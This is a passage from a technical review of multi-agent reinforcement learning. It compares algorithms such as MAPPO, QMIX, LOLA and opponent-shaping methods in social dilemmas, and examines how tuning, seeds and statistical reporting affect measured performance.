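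In predator-prey, MAPPO's predators scored far higher than any other algorithm's. DQN's prey was the best at escaping, and MADDPG's results were close to DQN's. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAPPO's predators had learned to cooperate, but each algorithm trained both the predators and their prey, so the high scores could also come from prey that were easy to catch. Similarly, DQN's prey may have escaped often because DQN's predators hunted badly. To separate these explanations, each algorithm's predators would have to chase every other algorithm's prey, as in MADDPG's original tests against DDPG.

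### Training for the worst case

MADDPG agents can become too specialised in beating the opponents they train with. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, tried to fix this with M3DDPG, in which each agent assumes that all the others will do whatever hurts it most. For agent i, the critic's target becomes

y = rᵢ + γ min Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′),

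where the minimum is over the other agents' actions and aᵢ′ comes from agent i's own target policy. The actor's update makes the same assumption.

Finding the true minimum at every update would take too long, so M3DDPG moves each of the other actions a single step in the harmful direction:

aⱼ* = aⱼ − α ∂Qᵢ/∂aⱼ.

Suppose robot B drives at a speed of 0.5 and the slope of A's critic with respect to B's speed is 0.4. With α = 0.1, A trains as if B drove at 0.46. If α is very small, M3DDPG is almost the same as MADDPG. If α is too large, the slope no longer predicts how the critic's value changes, and the agents may fail to learn.

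Li and colleagues report that M3DDPG agents significantly outperformed the baselines in four particle-world tasks with both teammates and opponents. But M3DDPG's single step finds only a nearby bad case. *ROMAX* (2021) points out that much worse actions may exist further away, so the agent can still do badly against an opponent with a very different strategy.

M3DDPG also treats teammates as enemies. A robot in the corridor would prepare for its partner to block it even when the two share a reward. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) reports that this made M3DDPG too pessimistic in cooperative and mixed tasks. Both criticisms come from papers proposing competing methods, but they follow from how M3DDPG works.

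Planning for the worst case may also fail to find an equilibrium. In matching pennies, heads and tails both have a worst case of −1, so an agent that considers only single actions has no reason to prefer either. At equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, which guarantees an average payoff of 0, but a deterministic actor can't randomize.

### What a direct comparison would need

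None of these studies compares all four algorithms in the same contest. IPPO and MAPPO have exact exploitability scores in three games. MADDPG's results come from matches and chases against particular opponents, and LOLA's come from a repeated game in which each policy consists of only five probabilities. None of the studies tests QMIX against an opponent that learns.

A fair test would need two teams with opposite rewards, because QMIX combines the value estimates of teammates and so needs more than one player per side. The actions should be discrete, and the game should be small enough to compute a best response for a whole team. Every method should get the same amount of data and an equally thorough search for good settings, including the entropy bonus where it applies. LOLA should also have to estimate its opponents' policy parameters from play, which would make the comparison fairer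 but LOLA's gradients less accurate.

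## What happens when the agents' interests only partly conflict?

A *public goods game* is a social dilemma that can have any number of players. Suppose four agents can each put one unit into a common pot, and every agent receives 0.4 for each unit in the pot, whether or not it contributed. If all four contribute, each ends up with 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, and if nobody does, each gets 0. But a contributor gets back only 0.4 of the unit it puts in, so a selfish agent loses 0.6 by contributing, whatever the others do.

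Now keep the game and change only the reward. A contribution gives the other three agents 1.2 between them. If each agent adds every other agent's payoff to its own with weight w, contributing changes its reward by

−0.6 + 1.2w,

which is zero at w = 0.5 and positive above that. If every agent instead receives the group's average payoff, a contribution costs the group 1 and returns 1.6, so each agent's reward rises by 0.6/4 = 0.15. Contributing is then the best choice for everyone, and the dilemma has gone.

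Agents trained on a shared reward have therefore played a different game. If they contribute, their algorithm has found a good team policy, but this is not evidence that it solved the dilemma. This applies to QMIX and standard MAPPO.

### Individual and shared rewards in nine dilemmas

The effect of the reward is just as large in more complicated games. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built nine grid worlds in which between two and seven agents each see an 11×11 window of cells:

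- In Coins, either of two players can pick up any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour costs that player 2.
- In three versions of Commons Harvest, agents eat apples that regrow faster when other apples are nearby. The chance of regrowth is 0.025 with at least three neighbouring apples, 0.001 with one and zero with none, so a patch that agents strip bare never recovers.
- In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river.
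- In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for 1, or mine gold with one to three others for 8 each.
- In Mushrooms, the blue mushrooms reward everyone except the agent that eats them.
- In Gift Refinement, tokens triple in number when an agent gives them away, up to twice.
- In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, which determine their payoffs when they meet.

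Guo and colleagues trained IPPO on individual rewards, on a shared reward, and on three mixtures in which each agent keeps part of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The table gives the average return for each value of w, the weight on another agent's reward relative to the agent's own.

| Environment | Individual reward | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
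| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

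Every column uses the same algorithm, but the return in Harvest: Open is more than six times as high with the shared reward as with the individual reward. In any comparison that gave one algorithm individual rewards and another a shared reward, most of the difference in return would come from the rewards.

Fully shared rewards aren't always best. In Clean Up, agents earned 1,780 at w = 0.5 and 970 with a fully shared reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier and reduces the lazy agent problem. The runs varied a lot, though, with a standard deviation of 340 at w = 0.5.

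Gift Refinement needed a shared reward. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of a strong incentive to free-ride, but the game's rules suggest another explanation. When an agent gives away a token, it loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so a gift changes the giver's reward by −1 + 3w, which is positive for any w above 1/3. At w = 0.5, giving should already raise the giver's reward, yet the agents earned 299 instead of 505. They may have had trouble learning to give, or taken too long to find a recipient.

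The study by Guo and colleagues includes only one of this report's four algorithms, MAPPO. They report that it did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms but fell behind IPPO with a shared reward in Harvest: Partnership and Gift Refinement. They write that MAPPO's central value function helps encourage prosocial behaviour. But their listed settings for MAPPO in Clean Up turn on shared rewards, which is enough to explain why its agents cleaned the river.

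They also blame the central critic for MAPPO's unstable training, but their Clean Up settings again suggest another cause, small batches. IPPO collected 1,000 steps from each of 256 parallel games before every update, while MAPPO collected 100 steps from each of 4, so MAPPO's batches were 640 times smaller. Yu and colleagues had found that MAPPO needs large enough batches.

VDN beat IPPO with individual rewards in several environments, including Coins and Mushrooms. VDN also trains on a team reward, so this result doesn't show that adding up values helps selfish agents cooperate.

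### Partners from outside the team

Agents that learned to cooperate from a shared reward may be helpless against a selfish partner. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on shared rewards with agents trained on individual ones. In Harvest: Open, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns by eating the last apple in a patch. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three cooperators cleaned the river, and a selfish agent could then eat without cleaning.

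*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reports the same weakness in a bargaining game. Two agents each bid between 0 and 5 for an item that is worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. An agent that bids a when the other bids b receives a / max(5, a + b) of the item's value to it.

If both bid 5 for the items they value more and 1 for the rest, each earns about 2.17 per item on average. If both always bid 5, each earns 1.5. If only one always bids 5, it earns 2.33 and its cooperative partner earns 1.33, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

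Ordinary PPO agents, each trained on its own reward, learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. The agents trained on the summed reward had no reason to retaliate during training, so they never learned to.

*Melting Pot*, a benchmark from which Guo and colleagues took most of their environments, makes this kind of encounter a standard test by putting trained agents into scenarios with partners they haven't met. A group therefore can't score well just by learning to cooperate among themselves. The benchmark is slow to run. Guo and colleagues estimate that a billion steps of its Coins game would take 150 or 1,300 hours, depending on the software library, while their own version takes less than three. But training curves from the faster version can't replace Melting Pot's test, because they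 show only how agents perform with the partners they trained with.

### LOLA in the Coin Game

LOLA is meant to make cooperation worthwhile for each agent without changing anyone's reward, but its best-known results come from simple repeated games. Foerster and colleagues tested whether it could work with neural networks in the *Coin Game*, on which Guo and colleagues based their Coins environment.

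A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid where one coin, red or blue, appears at a time. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone, which takes a sequence of moves instead of a single choice.

If a fraction p of the collected coins go to the agent of the same colour, the pair's total per coin is

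1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Agents that pick up every coin have p = 0.5 and a total reward of zero, and naive learners behaved roughly this way. LOLA agents reached a p of about 0.8 when they had access to each other's policy parameters, and about 0.6 when they had to model the other agent from its actions. By the formula, those values give total rewards of 0.6 and 0.2 per coin, out of a possible 1, so LOLA without access to the partner's parameters achieved only about a fifth of the gain from cooperation.

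### The same policy written differently

LOLA struggles with neural networks partly because its update depends on how the policy is parameterized. In the earlier example, robot B gives way with probability q and robot A gives way at k times that rate. When both always give way, A's shaping term is 2η, where η is B's assumed learning rate, and A keeps reciprocating fully only if the term is at least 1. With η = 0.2, the term is 0.4, so A starts to reciprocate less.

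If we instead write B's policy with a parameter φ, where q = 2φ, B can still behave exactly as before. But a change in φ moves q twice as far, and the gradient with respect to φ is also twice as large, so one learning step changes B's behaviour four times as much. A's shaping term becomes 8η, or 1.6, and A now keeps reciprocating, although neither the game nor the current behaviour has changed.

Zhao and colleagues showed in the iterated prisoner's dilemma that LOLA's results can depend on how the policies are parameterized. They applied a reversible transformation to the five policy parameters, so the agents could still represent all the same policies. LOLA always found tit-for-tat with the original parameters, given suitable settings, but never with the transformed ones. The problem is worse when one agent has to model the other from its actions, because many different sets of network weights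 produce the same actions, and LOLA's update depends on which set the modelling agent happens to fit.

Their repair, POLA (proximal LOLA), measures the size of a learning step by how much the agent's behaviour changes. Agent A looks for the new policy π that maximises

V_A(π, π_B′) − β D(π_A, π),

where D measures how differently the old and new policies act and β sets the penalty for changing. B's predicted next policy, π_B′, comes from the same kind of calculation: it is the policy that is best for B against π, minus a penalty for changing B's behaviour. No term depends on how either agent writes down its policy, so two agents that behave alike before the update also behave alike after it.

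Agents can rarely solve this exactly, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with many small gradient steps. They first tested the approximation in a two-player public goods game, where a player who contributes loses 1 and each player gains f/2. Over 20 runs per setting, LOLA with neural networks failed to find tit-for-tat when f was low, while POLA found it with either kind of policy. POLA also kept most of its performance after the transformation that made LOLA fail.

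POLA agents that could remember the whole game almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a partner that always defected. In the Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the highest cooperative score, and modelling the partner from its actions made them only slightly less cooperative. The LOLA agents quickly learned to defect, but the set-ups differed, so this doesn't directly contradict Foerster and colleagues' 80% figure.

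The method takes a lot of computing time because each update requires A to play many simulated games while it works out how B would learn. Zhao and colleagues also assumed that the agents knew the rules of the environment well enough to simulate it.

### LOQA and the cost of looking ahead

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid simulating the partner's learning. They assume that B already tends to choose actions that earn it more:

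π_B(b | s) = exp Q_B(s, b) / Σ exp Q_B(s, b′),

where the sum is over B's possible actions b′. A's behaviour affects how much each action earns B, so A can influence B's choices by changing what they lead to. Suppose B values refusing to give way at 1.5 and giving way at 1. By the formula, B refuses 62% of the time. If A starts to retaliate and the value of refusing falls to 0.5, B refuses only 38% of the time.

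A can estimate this effect from games it has already played. In the 3×3 Coin Game, with ten trained agents per method, LOQA agents averaged 0.30 with each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, LOQA averaged −0.05 and POLA −0.03. The paper's main text gives training times on one GPU of 2 hours for LOQA and 8 hours for POLA, but the appendix gives 15 minutes for LOQA.

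The difference grew with the size of the grid. Aghajohari and colleagues set a demanding standard that required agents to cooperate with each other and to resist an agent that always defected. All three LOQA runs met it at each grid size up to 6×6, and two of three met it at 7×7. No run of POLA or the older method M-FOS met it on any grid larger than 3×3. LOQA also reached the lower standards at least ten times faster.

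Some of this lead may come from tuning. Aghajohari and colleagues ran POLA and M-FOS with the settings recommended for those algorithms' released code at every grid size, but gave LOQA larger batches for these experiments. A larger grid also makes the Coin Game longer without adding agents. LOQA works only with discrete actions, and it can't be expected to influence a partner that doesn't choose actions based on expected return.

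### From two agents to seven

Advantage Alignment, the method that Duque and colleagues proposed, simplifies LOQA's idea further. It keeps PPO's clipped update and changes only the advantage. For agent A at step t, the new advantage is

A's advantage now + βγ × (A's discounted past advantages) × (B's advantage now),

where β sets the strength of shaping. Suppose that refusing to give way has an advantage of 0.2 for A and −1 for B, and that βγ is 0.5. If A's past advantages add up to 0.8, the result is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and A learns to refuse less often. If they add up to −0.8, it is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and A learns to refuse more. A therefore learns to help a partner when things have been going well for A, and to hurt it when they haven't.

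Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form under certain conditions on the policies. Their version needs no second derivatives and works with continuous actions. In the bargaining game, agents trained with it cooperated with each other, and a partner that always bid high did not exploit them.

Advantage Alignment was also tested in Melting Pot's open version of Commons Harvest, where each agent sees an image of only part of the map. Five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two exploiters. On a scale where random agents score 0 and a baseline trained to exploit scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two test scenarios. None of the other methods, which included PPO with individual and with summed rewards, averaged more than 0.94.

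This game is much harder than the Coin Game, and the selfish partners make it a better test of cooperation. But Duque and colleagues followed the rules of a Melting Pot contest and took the score from the best of ten trained agents, so the score doesn't show how reliably the method works. The result also covers only one of Melting Pot's many games.

Lee, Wang and colleagues planned to include LOQA and Advantage Alignment in their 2026 tournament but left them out because neither passed their reproduction checks. A failed reproduction can result from errors in the new code as easily as from problems with the original method, but the strongest results for shaping in larger games still need confirmation from another group.

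Other recent work drops the explicit formula for the partner's learning. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derive an unbiased policy gradient that needs no higher derivatives. Their agents read long histories of play, from which they can infer how the others are learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes another family of methods, which treats shaping as a learning problem in itself. In M-FOS, an outer agent adjusts the policy of an inner agent that plays the game, and learns which adjustments increase long-run reward. Shaper merges the two agents into a single network with memory. Willi (2026), in *Intelligent Interaction at Scale*, presents Shaper as a way to apply shaping in grid worlds with long episodes.

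### Do shaping methods solve social dilemmas?

Shaping helps an agent get what it wants from a learning partner, which may not be mutual cooperation. In Lee, Wang and colleagues' tournament, the winning method, DUOS, got a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma by the end, while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. When they froze DUOS's policy after training and replayed the matches, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore extracted cooperation by changing its behaviour as its partner learned.

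Shaper had the highest score in the Coin Game against other methods and the lowest with a copy of itself. In Chicken, both Shaper and M-FOS learned to drive straight, and they had the two lowest scores with their own copies. Lee, Wang and colleagues suspect this is because both had trained only against naive learners, which they could exploit. M-FOS also did badly with its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma, but a version that trained partly against another M-FOS learner came close to full cooperation. So whether a shaping method cooperates or exploits can depend on its training partners.

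A method that works in a small game may not work in a larger one. DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, but the version trained for the Coin Game learned an update almost identical to an ordinary policy gradient and showed no visible opponent shaping.

The methods also differ in what they need to know about the partner:

| Method | Largest test described here | Partners in that test | Information about the partner |
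|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Coin Game, two agents | Another LOLA agent | Policy parameters or a model fitted to its actions; its rewards |
| POLA | Coin Game, two agents | Another POLA agent; a constant defector | The same as LOLA, plus a simulator of the game |
| LOQA | 7×7 Coin Game, two agents | Another LOQA agent; a constant defector | Its rewards, and its action values or an estimate of them |
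| Advantage Alignment | Commons Harvest, seven agents | Four copies and two exploiters | Its rewards, to estimate its advantages |
| Shaper | Coin Game, two agents | Other shaping methods, a naive learner and its own copy | Only the history of play |

Adding agents makes the problem harder in a way that doesn't show up in two-player tests. In the public goods game from the start of this section, suppose that B stops contributing and A responds by withholding its own unit. B saves 0.6 per round and loses only 0.4, so it still gains by not contributing. Contributing can become B's better choice only if a second agent also withholds, which raises B's loss to 0.8. The retaliation also lowers the payoffs of the agents that kept contributing. With two players and a return of 0.67 each, a single retaliator is enough, because B saves 0.33 and loses 0.67.

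Advantage Alignment doesn't directly address this difficulty. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out a version for several agents in which A multiplies every partner's current advantage by the same total of A's own past advantages. If B's free-riding has hurt A, the update pushes A to be harsher towards everyone, not just B. The five copies in Commons Harvest may have coped with this because they had all learned the same response and could hold back or retaliate together. Agents from separate training runs would not necessarily have learned the same response.

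## How much of a measured advantage comes from tuning, code and chance?

Several of the performance gaps in the earlier sections had causes other than the algorithms themselves. For example, a different gradient estimator improved MADDPG's results on some tasks, and a larger entropy bonus helped PPO in games with hidden information. Such choices include *hyperparameters*, the settings a researcher chooses before training, and *code-level optimisations*, program details that published descriptions of an algorithm often leave out. Changing either can reverse a ranking, even when the algorithms' published descriptions stay the same.

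### Changing a ranking without changing an algorithm

Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such choices matter for QMIX in StarCraft battles. (This is not the 2025 paper by Hu, Cui and colleagues in the QMIX section.) They changed one setting at a time:

| Change | Battle | Gain in win rate (points) |
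|---|---|---|
| Adam instead of RMSProp as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes | corridor | 100 |
| Network layers of 256 units instead of 64 | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 18 |
| Random exploration phased out over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 | 6h_vs_8z | 38 |
| The same change in exploration | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 23 |

In one study, training collapsed when the exploration phase was extended to 1 million steps, and QMIX was less stable with a replay buffer of 20,000 episodes than with one of 5,000.

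The number of games a program plays in parallel matters because it changes how often the agents learn. Suppose a study allows 10 million steps and each episode lasts 100 steps. A program that plays one game at a time and updates after each episode makes 100,000 updates. One that plays eight games at once and updates after each batch makes only 12,500. Hu and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of data, fewer parallel games gave better results but took longer and made training less stable. *CTC*, a 2025 benchmark, used the official code of nine methods. Some of these programs played games in parallel and others didn't, so *CTC* plots the two groups separately.

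Reward scale can change the balance between parts of a learning rule. Multiplying every reward by 100 without changing PPO's entropy bonus makes the bonus 100 times weaker relative to the rewards, unless the code rescales the advantages. Changing only some of the rewards can have a larger effect. In the matrix game with a top reward of 12, QMIX chooses the wrong actions. Hu and colleagues replaced the game's penalty of −12 with −0.5, which made the game much easier without changing the best pair of actions, and QMIX then found that pair.

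How a program scales continuous actions affects learning. Suppose a robot's speed must lie between 0 and 1, and an untrained network produces numbers scattered around 0. If the program changes every negative number to 0, the robot stands still about half the time at first. If it rescales the numbers so that −1 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, the robot starts at around half speed and gets much more varied experience.

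The length of training can also decide a comparison. On the map MMM2, QMIX led MAPPO after short training but not after long training. Even the game itself may differ between two programs that call it by the same name. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives an example from single-agent Atari games. Two popular libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life, while two others continue until the game is over. This setting alone had a large effect on DQN's scores.

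*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that tuning hyperparameters alone substantially improved every algorithm it covers. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that which algorithm appears best depends on the data, the metric and the tuning budget, which is the number of hyperparameter settings a researcher tries for each algorithm. A new method therefore has an advantage if its inventors tune it carefully but copy the baseline's settings from an old paper.

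Some results hold even when the code changes. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) trained IPPO agents for the cooperative game Yokai with many different implementation details. Agents from different implementations worked together about as well as agents from the same one. But this result applies only to competent agents, because the study first discarded every implementation whose agents did badly with their own training partners.

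### QMIX against its successors

Several methods from 2020 and 2021 loosened QMIX's monotonic mixing constraint, and their inventors reported that they outperformed QMIX in StarCraft. Hu and colleagues noticed that the programs also differed in other ways. In one battle, QPLEX's mixing network had 476,000 parameters, compared with 41,000 for QMIX's. QPLEX ranked ahead of QMIX in some papers but behind it in another.

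They first tuned QMIX separately for each battle. They then used two battles to search for one general setting per algorithm, and compared the algorithms on nine hard battles and a predator-prey task. Each algorithm had five runs and 10 million steps per battle, and the networks were closer in size than in the original programs. The table shows median win rates in per cent. The last two columns repeat Yu and colleagues' results from the MAPPO section.

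| Battle | QMIX before tuning | QMIX tuned per battle | QMIX, general setting | QMIX (Yu and colleagues) | MAPPO (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 84 | 90 | 90 | 75.8 | 89.1 |
| MMM2 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 93 | 75 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 93 | 84 | 9.4 | 88.3 |
| corridor | 0 | 100 | 100 | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 | 100 | 39.1 | 93.8 |

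In Yu and colleagues' tests on 6h_vs_8z, MAPPO led QMIX by 79 points. Its lead over QMIX with the general setting would be 4 points. Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, partly because the StarCraft version can matter, but the differences between the QMIX columns are as large as most differences between algorithms in this field.

With the general settings, QMIX also scored higher than its successors, averaging 94.9%, compared with 92.7% for Qatten, 92.5% for QPLEX and 90.5% for Weighted QMIX. VDN averaged 91.2%. Hu and colleagues conclude that loosening the constraint doesn't help in these tasks. They also removed the constraint from two actor-critic methods that don't need it to choose actions, and both learned more slowly.

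The evidence that the successors' advantage disappears is stronger than the evidence that QMIX is better. QMIX beat VDN by a total of 35 points over the nine battles, but 32 of those came from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the two battles used for tuning. Hu and colleagues also gave VDN and Weighted QMIX the settings they had chosen for QMIX, reasoning that such similar methods have similar best settings. This may have favoured QMIX. The result may also not hold outside these tasks, since QPLEX generally did better than QMIX in Papadopoulos and colleagues' benchmark of tasks without opponents.

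### What the audits found

One reanalysis can't show how common such problems are. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) recorded how algorithms were tested in each of 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published from 2016 to 2022.

| Practice | Papers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| States the number of training runs | 53 |
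| Gives a measure of spread between runs | 49 |
| Tests in more than one environment | 38 |
| Releases the code | 36 |
| States how many episodes each evaluation used | 26 |
| Uses a statistical test | 1 |

QMIX appeared in 35 of the papers, more than any other algorithm, so Gorsane and colleagues used it to check whether papers agree on a baseline's performance. Reported win rates varied widely on several StarCraft maps. On MMM2, the game version and the length of training explained some of the spread, but papers that matched on these and every other reported detail still disagreed. A new method's measured advantage over QMIX can therefore depend on which QMIX results it is compared with.

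The choice of maps can also affect the measured advantage. Gorsane and colleagues took the original data from a comparison on 14 StarCraft maps, in which QMIX was clearly better than VDN. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in the papers they had read, QMIX and VDN performed equally well and VDN learned faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps out of 14, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the results has many chances to find a set that favours their method.

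A year later, *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022. Results for QMIX still varied widely, except on easy maps that almost any method can win. The share of papers without a measure of spread fell only slightly, from 33.8% to 31%. (The text describes the 31% as papers that do show spread, but the earlier count rules that out.) Encouragingly, researchers were using fewer of the easy maps.

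Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard evaluation protocol. Each algorithm gets ten training runs, with 2 million steps for off-policy methods and 20 million for on-policy ones. Every 10,000 steps, training pauses for 32 test episodes. After training, the best policy found plays 320 new episodes. The protocol requires researchers to tune all baselines with the same computing budget, report every setting, and publish the raw data. The designers of an environment, not its users, choose the compulsory tasks.

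The rule about the best policy can favour on-policy methods. With a test every 10,000 steps, it selects from about 2,000 policies for an on-policy method and about 200 for an off-policy method. The new episodes remove any luck in the earlier tests, but a method whose performance fluctuates still benefits from having more policies to select from.

### Two equal algorithms, five runs each

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting values and the exploratory actions. Runs with different seeds can end very differently. Suppose that in any run, algorithms A and B each have a 70% chance of learning a policy that wins 90% of games and a 30% chance of getting stuck with one that wins 20%. Both then have a true average win rate of 69%.

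A researcher runs each algorithm five times. A gets stuck once and B three times:

- A: 90, 90, 90, 90, 20. The mean is 76 and the median 90.
- B: 90, 90, 20, 20, 20. The mean is 48 and the median 20.

A seems to lead by 28 points on the mean and 70 on the median. Chance alone produces a gap of at least 28 points between the means, in either direction, in about 30% of such experiments, and a gap of at least 70 between the medians in 27%. With ten runs each, the chance of a 28-point gap between the means falls to about 8%.

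A *confidence interval* makes this uncertainty visible. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual 95% interval is

m ± t · s/√n,

where t is about 2.78 for five runs. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean, provided the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The interval for the difference between A and B runs from about −23 to 79 points. It includes zero, so the data don't show that A is better.

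A researcher can also work out in advance how many runs to make. To detect a true difference Δ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each algorithm needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with training language models, works this out for a σ of 5 points: 16 runs for a difference of 5 points and 99 for a difference of 2. Multi-agent training can be far noisier. MAPPO's six runs in 3s5z_vs_3s6z had a standard deviation of 34 points, and at that level it would take about 182 runs per algorithm to detect a difference of 10.

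Few researchers have the resources for that, but the first few extra runs help most. *CRAX* (2026), a single-agent benchmark, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three seeds, the order of the methods was still unclear.

### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Another way to get more from a few runs is to pool them across tasks. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* (IQM) for this, following earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues on single agents. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For example, the mean of the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 8.6 is 1.5, which is higher than seven of the eight scores because of one outlier. The IQM averages 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 0.55. The median is also 0.55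 here, but it depends on only the middle scores, so it usually varies more from one experiment to the next.

The *stratified bootstrap* puts an interval around the IQM. Suppose an algorithm has ten runs on each of five tasks. A program draws ten scores at random from the first task's ten, putting each score back before the next draw, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the other tasks and calculates the IQM of all 50 draws. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these IQMs form the interval. "Stratified" means the program draws from each task separately, so every task keeps its weight.

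The bootstrap can't account for outcomes that never occurred in the runs. In the example above, there is a 17% chance that none of an algorithm's five runs gets stuck. Every bootstrap sample would then consist of five 90s, and the interval would shrink to the single value 90, although the true mean is 69. More runs on the same tasks also can't show how an algorithm would do on new ones. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) tested agents on a fixed set of maps and concluded that claims about other maps needed more maps, not more seeds.

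### Averages and selections that mislead

Tasks often have very different reward scales, so averaging raw rewards can change which method appears better. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) lists reference scores for two of the particle-world tasks. In Spread, random play earns −79.14 and expert play −28.46. In Adversary, random play earns −13.26 and expert play −1.75. Suppose method X gets a quarter of the way from the random score to the expert score in Spread and matches the random score in Adversary, while method Y matches the random score in Spread and the expert score in Adversary. The raw averages are −39.9 for X and −40.4 for Y, so X appears better. If we put each task on a scale from 0 for random play to 100 for expert play, X averages 12.5 and Y averages 50.

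Some papers instead set 0 and 1 at the worst and best scores among the algorithms they compare, as Gorsane and colleagues' protocol does. An algorithm's normalized score then depends on which others are in the comparison, a problem that fixed reference scores avoid. Suppose A beats B by 90 to 80 on one task and loses by 50 to 60 on another. If only these two are compared, both average 0.5 after normalization. If a third algorithm scores 0 on the first task and 45 on the second, A's average becomes 0.67 and B's 0.94, although their raw scores haven't changed.

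Comparing the best of a large group with the best of a small one favours the large group. Suppose 22 algorithms all have a true score of 50, and chance makes their measured scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. If two are "classic" and 20 are "modern", the best classic algorithm will score about 56 on average and the best modern one about 69. The same happens when a researcher tries 20 settings for one method and two for another. Running the winners again with new seeds, as Rudolph and colleagues did in their study of PPO, removes the luck that helped them win.

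Dropping failed runs hides unreliability. Suppose one method wins 90% of games in every run, while another wins 92% in four runs out of ten and 20% in the other six. The second method's average over all ten runs is 48.8%, but if its inventors leave out the six failures as "crashed", it appears better, at 92% to 90%. A researcher can, however, fairly repeat a run that stopped because of a power cut. *CausalNav* (2026) prints the result of every seed so that readers can check that no failed run is missing.

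The IQM can have a similar effect, because it discards the lowest quarter of scores. In *SUN* (2026), one version of the new method collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. It came second by IQM but fifth by median. *Jaxolotl* (2026) uses the ordinary mean so that poor results on difficult tasks still count.

### Has practice improved?

Recent papers vary a lot in how many runs they use per method. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* used 30 seeds per method. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) used ten, with a table of results for every task and a tuning budget of 40 trials per task, although it took some settings from an existing library. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) used three runs per method and states that its program never passed the seed numbers to the random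 number generators. The runs were still independent, so their spread is meaningful, but no run can be reproduced from its seed. These examples show that better practice is possible, but unlike the audits' counts, they can't show whether it has become normal.

Researchers also disagree about whether to combine tasks into one score. Castro argues for reporting results per game. In single-agent Atari tests, the ranking of DQN and its successor Rainbow changed dramatically with the choice of games, and the best settings also vary from game to game. An average hides both kinds of variation. *SUN* is a milder example. Its best version ranks first on every combined score, but a baseline has the best result in four of the 26 individual comparisons.

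*SACHI* (2026) argues instead for a combined score, because a method that does well on one task and badly on another can look good or bad depending on which result its inventors highlight. A complete table of results also prevents this selection if the researchers fix the list of tasks before they see any results. A combined score measures only how an algorithm does on average over a particular set of tasks. If MADDPG beat MAPPO by 20 points in trust games and lost by 20 in reciprocity games, their averages over both would be equal.

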